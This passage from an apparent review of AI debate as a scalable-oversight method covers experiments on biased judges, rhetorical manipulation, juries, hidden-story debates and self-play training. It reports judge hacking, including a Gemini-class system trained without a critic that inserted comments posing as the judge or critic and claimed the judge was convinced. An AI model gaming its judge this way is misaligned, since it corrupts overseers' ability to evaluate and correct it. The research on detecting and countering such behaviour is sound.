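The judge also has to believe the right accusation of bias. In the holiday debate, the Bali debater can say that a vivid story about a plane crash is distorting the judge's sense of the risk. The Alaska debater can answer that the judge likes Bali only because of flattering photographs. Either accusation could be true, and the judge has to decide between them using the same judgement that the bias affects.

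Pointing out a bias should work best when the judge already disapproves of it, as most people disapprove of bias based on job applicants' names. A judge who considers the bias common sense doesn't have that reason to change.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct a mistaken belief. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and wrote one true and one false general belief about each. For example, someone who falsely believes that supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to think that US policy in the 1970s merely supported exploratory research on them, when it restricted an existing market. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the judges started with the false general belief.

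Two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two specific claims. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters didn't know what the judge believed, so they couldn't tailor their arguments to those beliefs. Each person judged one debate and chose between the claims before and after reading it.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate. With consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment had five versions and 507 participants, but the debate result comes from only one version. Its percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards.

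This result is encouraging but modest. Guessing between two claims gives 50 per cent accuracy, so the judges went from somewhat worse than guessing to somewhat better. Debate would have produced about half of the improvement if it had only made the judges doubt their beliefs and guess. The consultancy group started near 50 per cent, so guessing would not have improved its accuracy much. The two groups finished nine percentage points apart, which could easily happen by chance with 80 or 90 people in each.

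Carro and colleagues also tested whether the correction carried over by asking another group, after the debate, about a different claim on the same general topic. These judges were right 58.4 per cent of the time, almost the same as the first group, but this was not statistically distinguishable from guessing.

Confident judges were more often right. In the groups that judged the claim they had read about, 61 per cent of verdicts were correct after debate, and the figure was 74 per cent among judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Developers could therefore train only on confident verdicts, though they would have to discard many debates. But a system could defeat this filter by learning to make judges confident. In this experiment, consultancy raised judges' confidence without raising their accuracy.

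*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) describes an earlier experiment on beliefs that people hold more firmly. Judges with mainstream views and judges with sceptical views assessed claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and debate again did better than consultancy. According to Carro and colleagues, the human judges in this experiment started from higher accuracy and improved less than the judges in theirs. People may find it harder to give up a view on climate change than one on supersonic aircraft, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show this.

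Judges may also have beliefs about the system they are judging. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 people to answer two-choice questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The participants read an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, which they knew was usually right, and then researched the question online. They became more confident in GPT-4's answers after the research, even when those answers were wrong.

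Debates of several turns may reduce this problem, but Recchia and colleagues did not test them. When both debaters are copies of the same system, its reputation favours neither side, unless the judge can guess which answer the system would have given on its own.

### AI judges with assigned beliefs

AI models would judge most training debates, so their beliefs matter too. Carro and colleagues instructed several models to hold either the true or the false general belief. The table gives the accuracy of one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.

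| Assigned belief | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 91.4% | 93.4% | 92% | 75% |
| False | 13.1% | 8.1% | 11% | 21% |

Average accuracy barely changed under either method, but the two groups moved in opposite directions. After a debate, each group held its assigned belief slightly more strongly. The threshold model predicts this for weak judges, who can always find something in a debate that supports the view they already hold. After consultancy, both groups moved away from their assigned beliefs, probably because the consultant argued for the true claim in some sessions and the false one in others.

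Other models behaved differently. When the judge was assigned a false belief, debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent but lowered that of GPT-5.2 from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent. Without an assigned belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

The results with assigned beliefs are hard to interpret. The models were told to answer from a given perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may have been following the first part of its instructions rather than failing to recognise a strong argument. The fall in Gemma's accuracy can't be explained this way, so it is clearer evidence of the risk of using weak models as judges.

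### Rhetoric

The way a debater presents an argument can still mislead a judge with no prior opinion. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates based on four detective stories they had not read. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had to stick to the facts of the story.

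Liu and colleagues wrote 68 debates, four plain and 64 manipulated. In each manipulated debate, one side used one of four techniques meant to exploit a known bias. Three of the techniques were speaking at greater length, adding legal or technical jargon, and using fallacies such as attacking a position the opponent doesn't hold. The fourth changed where facts from the opening came up again, to exploit anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one hears first. The researchers applied each technique to the honest side in some debates and the dishonest side in others, to separate its effect from the effect of being right.

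The techniques moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise win half its debates would win about 59 per cent of them by using a technique. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but the groups were too small to establish an effect for any single technique. The longer speeches also contained an additional reason, so some of the effect of length may have been a reasonable response to a stronger case.

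Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches and left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent couldn't tell the judge that the jargon was empty or that an argument was fallacious. Debate depends on such replies. The result therefore measures how much rhetoric influences a judge when nobody objects to it.

Liu and colleagues also kept only debates in which the technique changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and moved none in the opposite direction. This probably makes the effect larger than it would be for techniques chosen at random. But training selects arguments similarly, by reinforcing whatever wins, so the selected debates may be a better guide to what a dishonest debater would say after training.

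After giving their verdicts, the judges said whether they had noticed any bias. The 88 who correctly identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others. Spotting the technique may have protected them, but judges who had already decided against a side may also have been more willing to call it biased. Only 30 per cent identified the manipulated side, which suggests that most judges would need an opponent to point out the manipulation.

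Speaking order seemed to matter more than rhetoric. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. However, the honest side spoke first in every debate on two of the stories and second in every debate on the other two, so the difference could partly reflect how hard the stories were. From these figures, overall accuracy also appears to have been close to guessing, so the debates gave judges little help in resisting the rhetoric.

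Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who gave other reasons. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists that direct judges to the evidence and to whether each side answered the other's points. They note that such methods have reduced variation between judges in courtrooms. Judges who agree more are not necessarily right more often, so researchers would need to test checklists on debates with known answers.

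A trained system might be much more persuasive than these debaters. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. AI judges may be no safer, since two academics in Ireland found that skilled advocates could talk an AI judge into a verdict, as reported in Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*.

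The people in the tests by Hackenburg and colleagues had no equally capable system arguing the other side. Debate would give them one, which is a reason to prefer it to consultancy. We don't yet know whether the two systems' persuasive powers would cancel out. They might not if some techniques work better for false claims, for instance because a liar can choose whichever story sounds best while an honest debater has to describe what happened.

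### Errors that training can find

A judge who is wrong about 1 per cent of claims does little harm if the claims come up at random, but a debater trained to win will look for the claims the judge gets wrong. Researchers call this judge hacking. In one training run by Kenton and colleagues, a system without an opponent learned to write that the judge was already convinced.

An opponent can help even when the judge stays the same. In experiments with images, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* found that consultancy became less accurate as the system grew more capable, while debate stayed about as accurate. But debate barely did better than combining the judge's opinions on many random parts of the image. The complexity argument predicts that an opponent will lead the judge to the decisive evidence, but in these experiments the opponent seemed mainly to discourage exploitation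 of the judge.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from Irving's team at the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a debate that stays safe when people make a limited number of errors in unknown places. It assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly. Alice and Bob argue as in the earlier protocols, but Bob may also mark up to a fraction ε of all the questions that a human judge could face. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the judge's answer with his own.

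Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and people are wrong about at most 100. If Alice's false claim relies on those errors, Bob can mark the questions and correct the answers. He can also mark questions that people answer correctly, so Alice can't win with a true claim that depends on only a few answers. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives any changes Bob is allowed to make. As with obfuscated arguments, making debate safe means rejecting some true conclusions.

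Bob can't list every question he would mark because there are too many, so the developers save a copy of him at the start, as in cross-examination, and ask the copy about each question as it comes up. They test the copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. The copy would have to work out in advance which questions will matter, which could be very hard.

A more basic problem is deciding which questions to count when measuring how often people are wrong. People might be wrong about only 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer nearly every debate to those questions. Developers could instead count errors on the questions that trained debaters raise, which developers can observe. They would then have to show that people are reliable on those questions, which may be very strange.

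A commenter on the post pointed out the opposite danger. The questions relevant to a particular dispute may be such a tiny fraction of all possible questions that Bob could mark every one of them, leaving Alice unable to prove anything. The commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. One reply was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lower it slightly. This would give developers as much protection as they could get while still making progress, but it wouldn't show that the protection was enough.

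### Juries

Several judges might make fewer errors than one. In August 2025, Irving posted a research agenda for The Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. One of its questions is whether developers should pool people's judgements, give more weight to confident ones, or let judges confer before they decide.

The classic argument for juries is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It is the first and simplest result in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. Suppose each judge chooses between two answers, is right with the same probability, and votes independently. If that probability is above one half, the majority is more reliable than any one judge, and its reliability approaches certainty as judges are added. Below one half, the majority is less reliable than any one judge and gets worse as judges are added.

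If 11 judges are each independently right 60 per cent of the time, the chance that a majority of them are right is about 75 per cent. This is the sum of the chances that exactly 6, 7 and so on up to 11 are right. The chance that exactly k are right is C(11, k) × 0.6<sup>k</sup> × 0.4<sup>11−k</sup>, where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 11.

| Number of judges | Majority right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
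|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Juries therefore have a threshold of their own, and Irving and Askell note that majority votes amplify bad judgement as well as good. Suppose each judge is right 60 per cent of the time on most questions but only 40 per cent on a few. A jury of 11 does better than a single judge on questions chosen at random. But if a liar can steer the debate to one of the questions judges usually get wrong, the liar's chance of winning is 75 per cent against the jury, compared with 60 per cent against a single judge.

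A larger jury also helps little if its members share a bias, because their votes are then not independent. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that juries could reduce this risk if their members are diverse enough not to make the same errors. On this view, a jury should be assessed on the claims a hostile debater could steer it towards, rather than on typical ones.

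Carro and colleagues grouped the verdicts of people who had each judged a debate into juries. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. With equal votes, it rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent. Most of this improvement came from the debate rather than the voting, because the same people were individually right about 61 per cent of the time after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach about 67 per cent by Condorcet's formula, so the weighted result is roughly what a very small jury would achieve.

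Groups of people were no more accurate after discussing the debate (62.2 per cent) than before (63.0 per cent). Among AI judges, the effect of discussion depended on how varied the panel was. Accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, though this may have been chance. It rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in panels of different models with different personas. Requiring three copies of Claude to agree on a verdict lowered accuracy by about five points.

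The panels of copies went wrong partly because judges conformed. Judges in the minority were much more likely than those in the majority to change their answer. In panels of seven copies, minority judges with the true belief gave up the right answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while those with the false belief adopted it only 8.6 per cent of the time. In mixed panels the pattern reversed, and minority judges gave up the right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and adopted it 27.8 per cent of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that the result for copies could count against the central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This is weak evidence, however, because the judges were sincerely following an assigned belief, and nobody had trained them to expose each other's mistakes.

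These experiments measure how well juries judge ordinary claims. The debaters had to defend the statements they were given and couldn't search for the topics on which a jury was weakest. Diversity might protect a jury against such a search, unless its members all share an error that a debater can find.

### A bias that survives every reply

Suppose the judge in the holiday debate accepts that the risk of a plane crash is tiny but still can't face flying to Bali. The Bali debater explains why vivid stories mislead people, and the judge agrees but still chooses Alaska. If no reply changes this, every branch where someone mentions a crash ends with Alaska. An optimal Alaska debater will mention it, so by backward induction the value of the whole tree is Alaska.

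Both debaters can foresee this, so after enough training they will both propose Alaska at the start, and neither will need to mention the crash. Researchers who read the transcripts will see two systems agreeing on an answer, with no sign that the judge's fear produced it. They could discover the fear only by testing how the judge would respond in debates that the trained systems no longer have.

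More skilful debaters won't correct the result, because the honest side has already made the best reply available and it didn't work. Longer debates won't either, unless the extra time lets the judge calm down. Optimal play leads to Alaska whether or not the judge would keep the fear after full reflection. The reflective verdict is Alaska if the judge would keep it and Bali if not.

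## Experiments with judges who know less than the debaters

Researchers can't ask an idealised judge for a verdict, so they use the answer of better-informed people instead. In the most common design, the debaters read a long story and argue over a question about it that has two possible answers. The judge hears the debate without reading the story. The researchers measure how often the judge chooses the answer that people give after reading the whole story.

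Most of these studies take their questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used only questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader got right without a time limit. A judge can't answer such questions by guessing from the wording, but there is good evidence that someone who has read the whole story can answer them.

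### What a fair test requires

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell list conditions that an experiment should meet for its results to be evidence about future AI debaters. The table shows how Michael and colleagues met six of them.

| Condition | Reason | Hidden-story version |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers know the right answer | They couldn't otherwise tell whether debate worked | Readers without a time limit had agreed on it |
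| The wrong answer is plausible | An obvious falsehood would lose before any judge | They used the wrong option that readers had found most tempting |
| Debaters know more than the judge | Otherwise it would be enough to ask the judge | Only the debaters saw the story |
| A full proof doesn't fit into the debate | Otherwise one debater could win without facing a reply | Debaters could quote 250 characters per turn from a story of about 27,700 |
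| The judge can check some facts | Otherwise it is one debater's word against the other's | The software marked genuine quotations |
| Nothing else gives the liar away | An AI liar may not have the same habits | The judge saw neither speech until both were finished, because liars often took longer |

Irving and Askell also ask for enough questions and participants for statistical analysis and, if possible, for realistic tasks and tests of known biases. They warn that one experiment may be unable to meet every condition. Questions about science fiction stories aren't realistic tasks, and they don't test bias because the judge has no opinion about what happens in the stories.

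### Debates about a hidden story

In the first two studies, both from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate QuALITY questions, for one turn and then for two. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues let the debates run longer. They recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, most of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. After each round, the judge could ask questions, and had to give a probability for each answer and decide whether to continue. For comparison, they ran consultancies, in which a single person argued for an answer that was right half the time. They also ran both formats with OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of the human debaters.

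| Who argued | Judge right after debate | Judge right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 debates) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 debates) | 80% (76 sessions) |

Judges nearly always began close to 50 per cent. Some of the official answers were ambiguous or wrong, so Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5 per cent. Debate between people took judges about four-fifths of the way from guessing to that ceiling, and consultancy took them a little over half. Debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy is statistically significant, but with this many sessions the true figure could be between almost zero and about 20 points. The debaters revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story on average.

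Having an opponent helped judges mainly by bringing out evidence. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, a dishonest consultant withheld the key passage and the judge never extracted it. In a debate, the opponent can quote that passage.

When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate had no advantage, partly because GPT-4 was a poor liar. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for GPT-4. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. About a third of what it quoted in debates repeated passages the judge had already seen.

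In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters. They kept the hidden story and the verified quotations, but had the debaters produce several arguments and use the one most likely to persuade the judge. As the debaters became more persuasive, the verdicts became more accurate. Selecting for persuasiveness helped debaters more when they defended the right answer, as the central claim predicts.

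Consultancy showed the opposite trend, but a talk called *Empirical Progress on Debate* points out that the comparison is flawed because the AI judge believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. Since the consultant was wrong in half the sessions, such a judge will be right about half the time however well the consultant argues. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used a better-calibrated judge and still found that accuracy rose with the skill of debaters but not of consultants. Preliminary experiments by the NYU Alignment Research Group had been less clear, because accuracy also rose with skill in comparison conditions that lacked debate's distinctive features.

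### Debates with nothing hidden

Future AI systems may reason better than their judges as well as know more, and giving a judge more information doesn't close a gap in reasoning. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues therefore compared debates on nine tasks. In some, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

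Debate beat consultancy on every task, but results were mixed against a judge answering alone. When there was a hidden article, debate beat a judge who hadn't read it but didn't beat one who had. When nothing was hidden, debate gave weaker judges a small advantage or none. Kenton and colleagues wrote that a clear win over the judge alone would have been strong evidence for debate, but they hadn't found one. They remained hopeful partly because the judges' earlier training had probably prepared them to answer questions rather than assess debates.

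The researchers also let the AI system choose which answer to argue for. A consultant convinced the judge equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. In debate, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices but slightly worse at accepting right ones. This matters for training because a judge who believes the system's mistakes will reinforce them.

The results of a 2026 study, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, are less favourable to debate. The study used expert-level questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them right. In the debates, each model defended its own answer for five turns, with a much weaker model as judge. In the collaborative version, the two models tried to find out why they disagreed and could change their answers. The table gives averages over 12 combinations of models and question sets, with two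 simple rules for comparison.

| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Tossing a coin between the two answers | 50% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who don't see each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| Collaborative version | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the model that is right more often | 64.6% |

On average, then, judges were no more accurate after a debate than if they had tossed a coin. Even the collaborative version did slightly worse than always siding with the better model. Recchia and colleagues recommend that researchers check whether an oversight method beats simply deferring to the model. Deferring requires knowing which model is better, though, and it offers no protection if that model starts to mislead. Accuracy after debate also varied widely, from 33 to 69 per cent. In a separate test, stronger judges did slightly better with debate than with the collaborative version.

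### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a condition that would predict when debate works. One copy of a strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle. A second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison setup, the first copy defended its solution without a critic.

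Debate improved the verdicts in three of the five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better at recognising correct and incorrect solutions than the judge was when shown only the solution, and the judges checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges tended to summarise its speech instead of testing it. One of these judges did its own checking in at least 67 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in no more than 31 per cent with one. Elasky and colleagues treat this pattern as a hypothesis, because five pairings are too few to separate its effect from that of general ability.

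They later added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The scores below run from 0 to 1 and give equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct solutions and incorrect ones.

| Task and models (debater / judge) | Debate | Consultancy | Judge sees only the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
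| Logic, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of these eight rows as successes for debate over consultancy. In one of the five, gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did just as well with the solution alone. Debate beat consultancy there only because the consultant's speeches made the judge perform worse. Debate clearly beat both consultancy and the solution alone in four rows.

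Even there, the judge may have been copying the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, one measure of the judge's accuracy fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The questions critics get wrong are probably harder, which explains some of the fall, but Elasky and colleagues think judges were probably often just accepting the critic's opinion. Copying a better-informed critic raises accuracy when the critic is trying to help, but gives no protection against a critic that is trying to mislead. A commenter on the post objected that the method wasn't adversarial debate and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", because the critic was free to agree and both sides could win.

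Arcadia Alignment, a research group, did make the critic an opponent by instructing it to attack every solution, right or wrong. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then imitated training by selecting the solutions that the judge favoured. They measured how often the selected solutions were correct, which is what developers ultimately care about, rather than how often the judge was right.

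Without a critic, selecting the programs that the judge liked best made them less likely to work. Adding a critic reversed this. But using the most damaging critiques instead of typical ones made almost no difference on average. The main results cover only 28 problems, and Arcadia Alignment considers them inconclusive about whether a better critic helps. Selecting the most damaging critiques did help on half of the ten programming problems, where a stronger critic could work out a specific input that made the program fail.

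One of Arcadia Alignment's examples shows how little checking a judge may do. The program estimates how long a random walk takes to visit every point in a small network. The critic considers three points in a row, with the walk starting in the middle, notes that the program gives 6 steps, and claims that the right figure is 4. The judge's probability that the program is correct then drops to zero. This verdict is right, but the judge relied on a mistaken figure. The correct figure is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach an end and then an average of four to reach the other end.

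### Why the results differ

Debaters can more easily give a judge missing information than missing skill. Suppose the question is whether a captain knew that his ship was damaged. A quotation that shows him reading the engineer's report may settle it, and the judge can understand the quotation as well as the debaters can. A judge who can't follow a chemistry argument gains much less from seeing its decisive step. In the studies with hidden stories, some of the improvement probably came from debaters finding the right passage rather than from the judge reasoning better about it.

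Verified quotations also guarantee that the argument can end in a point the judge can settle, as the genuine pixels did in the experiment with handwritten digits. When nothing is hidden from the judge, both debaters may appeal to the same formula and disagree about whether it applies, and the judge may have no way to decide.

How well debate appears to work also depends on what it is compared with. A judge who believes everything a consultant says will be right 50 per cent of the time if a coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends. If the consultant picks its own answer and is right 80 per cent of the time, the judge will be too. A debate that produces 75 per cent accuracy would look much better than the first arrangement and worse than the second. Michael and colleagues chose the coin toss to represent the worst case of RLHF, in which people can't tell true outputs from false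 ones. That makes it a reasonable test of whether debate protects against dishonesty. To find out whether debate is worth the effort, researchers also need to know how accurate the judge would be alone.

The studies also seem to disagree about how much the length of a debate matters. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from short debates, and a quarter of the wrong verdicts in the human debates of Michael and colleagues came from judges who had stopped after one round. Yet Elasky and colleagues found that removing every speech after the critic's first changed almost nothing. This may be because their critic had already read the solution, so its first speech was a reply. In the hidden-story experiment, the debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, so a judge who stopped after one round had not seen either debater respond to the other.

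### From these debaters to optimal play

The argument for debate assumes optimal play, and none of these debaters came close to it. Irving and Askell say that an experiment should test whether the winning strategy is honest. If researchers choose debaters at random, the honest ones may win only because nobody has practised lying.

More skilled debating might help either side. In 46 per cent of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, so a stronger one might have won. Opportunities that dishonest debaters missed are harder to count, because researchers would have to invent better lies and guess whether the judge would have believed them. In at least one debate, the person defending the right answer decided that lying was the best way to win. Michael and colleagues conclude that only AI debaters under much stronger pressure to win could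 show whether some dishonest strategy defeats the method.

Many of the experiments also assigned the debaters opposite sides, so someone always argued for the truth. When debaters choose their own answers, two copies of a model may share the same mistaken belief, leaving nobody to argue against it. Elasky and colleagues let their critics choose, and most of the critics' errors were of this kind, in that they approved wrong solutions more often than they invented faults in right ones.

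Someone who has read the story is fully informed but not necessarily reflective. An idealised judge would also have had their biases pointed out, but a judge with no opinion about a fictional captain has few biases to correct. Carro and colleagues, whose judges often began with a false belief, found a much smaller benefit from debate. The right answer to a QuALITY question is also whatever the question's writer had in mind, so debaters sometimes argued about what the writer probably meant. The answer to a real user's ambiguous question depends on the user's aims and values, and none of the hidden-story experiments tested such questions.

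### How accurate the verdicts should be

Most of these studies test whether debate beats another method by a statistically significant margin. Beth Barnes thinks this is the wrong goal, and her physics debates aimed for 90 per cent accuracy instead. Detecting a modest difference takes many debates, so each one has to be quick and shallow. She would prefer fewer debates, with well-trained judges who study them closely, and a requirement that the verdicts be right almost every time.

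Sample-size calculations support her view. Researchers would need roughly 250 debates and 250 consultancies to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 74 to 84 per cent. But 29 correct verdicts in a row would be enough to reject, at the usual 5 per cent level, the hypothesis that judges are right only 90 per cent of the time. The two best judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them. This is promising, but the researchers picked out these judges by their results, so luck may have played a part.

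Barnes's standard requires questions with very reliable official answers. If 7.5 per cent of those answers are wrong or arguable, even an ideal judge will seem to make mistakes. Elasky and colleagues abandoned several problem sets for this reason.

High average accuracy can also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose a liar has an unanswerable obfuscated argument on one question in 20 and loses on the rest. Judges would be right 95 per cent of the time, and debate would easily beat consultancy. In the discussion where Barnes made her case, another researcher said that experiments since hers had been too underpowered to detect such arguments.

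## Whether training produces honest debaters

Nobody can build debaters that play optimally, so developers can only train systems to win more debates and hope that this makes them honest. This works only if training brings the debaters close to the game's equilibrium and debaters close to the equilibrium are mostly honest.

### Near-optimal play, cycles and persuasion

Irving and colleagues treated optimal play and honesty as separate problems. A debater can be nearly optimal without being nearly honest, because frequent lying may lower its win rate only slightly. For example, if an honest debater wins half its debates against an equally strong opponent and a debater that lies every time wins 48 per cent, the liar is within two percentage points of optimal play.

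How far a nearly optimal debater strays from honesty depends on the judge's instructions. Irving and colleagues thought it mattered how much the judge values hearing a better argument compared with having flaws pointed out. A debater that always loses when caught lying has a strong incentive not to lie, but small lies may barely reduce its chance of winning if the judge mainly rewards the stronger case.

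Training could also cycle, with honest debaters losing the ability to expose lies until lying wins debates again. Developers can try to prevent this by making the current debaters play against copies saved earlier in training, some of which still lie. DeepMind used a pool of old opponents for the first version of AlphaGo but not for later ones. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explained why self-play should converge, so they relied on its record in games.

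Because training may cycle, a long run of honest debates is less reassuring than it looks. The debaters may be honest only because neither has tried lying recently, and if so, nothing would correct a debater that suddenly started lying.

A more obvious worry is that a system trained to convince people will learn to deceive them. Irving and colleagues pointed out that ordinary reinforcement learning carries the same risk, and stressed that debate doesn't force either debater to lie. Some versions that researchers have since trained do force a debater to lie.

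### An early self-play experiment

In 2024 Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to debate questions about a story the judge could not see. The only earlier attempt to train debaters for this purpose had not clearly improved the judge's accuracy. At each turn the model wrote two versions of its speech, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate from both. Training favoured the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

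The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers first trained on human verdicts. Without that training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72 per cent of the time, although consultants were right only half the time.

After training, the debater beat its starting version in 82.5 per cent of debates. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, even though nobody had told the debaters or the judge which answers were right.

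To find out why debate helped, Arnesen and colleagues compared it with three forms of consultancy. The figures are averages over all of training.

| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, arguing for either answer | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, assessed separately | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The two sides can answer each other only in the last row's setup, which adds just two points. Debates with a single turn, in which neither side can reply, were as accurate as debates with two. Refutation therefore did little to improve accuracy, which is a difficulty for a proposal whose central claim is about refuting lies.

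Having an opponent seemed to change what the systems learned. The trained debater quoted 96 per cent more words from the story than it had before training. The trained consultant mostly repeated itself, and 98 per cent of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. When the researchers brought in a different judge, the ranking of the debaters hardly changed, but the ranking of the consultants changed a lot, apparently because the consultants had learned the quirks of one judge.

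The researchers assigned the sides, so one debater always defended the right answer. The experiment could therefore show that training makes debates more informative, but not that it leads a system to choose to defend the right answer.

### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues removed that limitation in their 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, in which a system trained without an opponent learned to fool its judge. In it, Alice writes her own solution to a mathematics problem, so training can change her answers as well as how she defends them.

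The researchers trained a single model, in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both Alice and her critic, Bob. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. Working alone, the judge solved about 67 per cent of the test problems. Alice started slightly below that and soon overtook it. For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice without a critic in one run and rewarded her directly for correct answers in another. The second run gives a rough upper limit on her accuracy.

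| Source of the reward | Highest share of correct solutions |
|---|---|
| Judge reads only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The improvement is only two points, based on four runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9 per cent chance that debate's peak is really higher, but admit that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

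The more important difference came after the peak, when accuracy levelled off with a critic but fell without one as training went on. Without a critic, developers would therefore have had to stop training at the peak. They would have needed the correct answers to identify it, and if they had those, they wouldn't need a judge.

Without a critic, Alice learned crude tricks. She inserted comments made to look as if they came from the judge or Bob, and by 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, Alice used none of these tricks late in training, though she still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

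Kenton and colleagues also looked for the cycles Irving and colleagues had feared. A steady win rate can't rule them out, because both sides may be changing together. So they matched versions of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Bob seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the run and Alice after about 40 per cent, and they found no clear cycle. This is encouraging, although comparing versions so close together might miss a slow cycle.

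### How reliable the judge stayed

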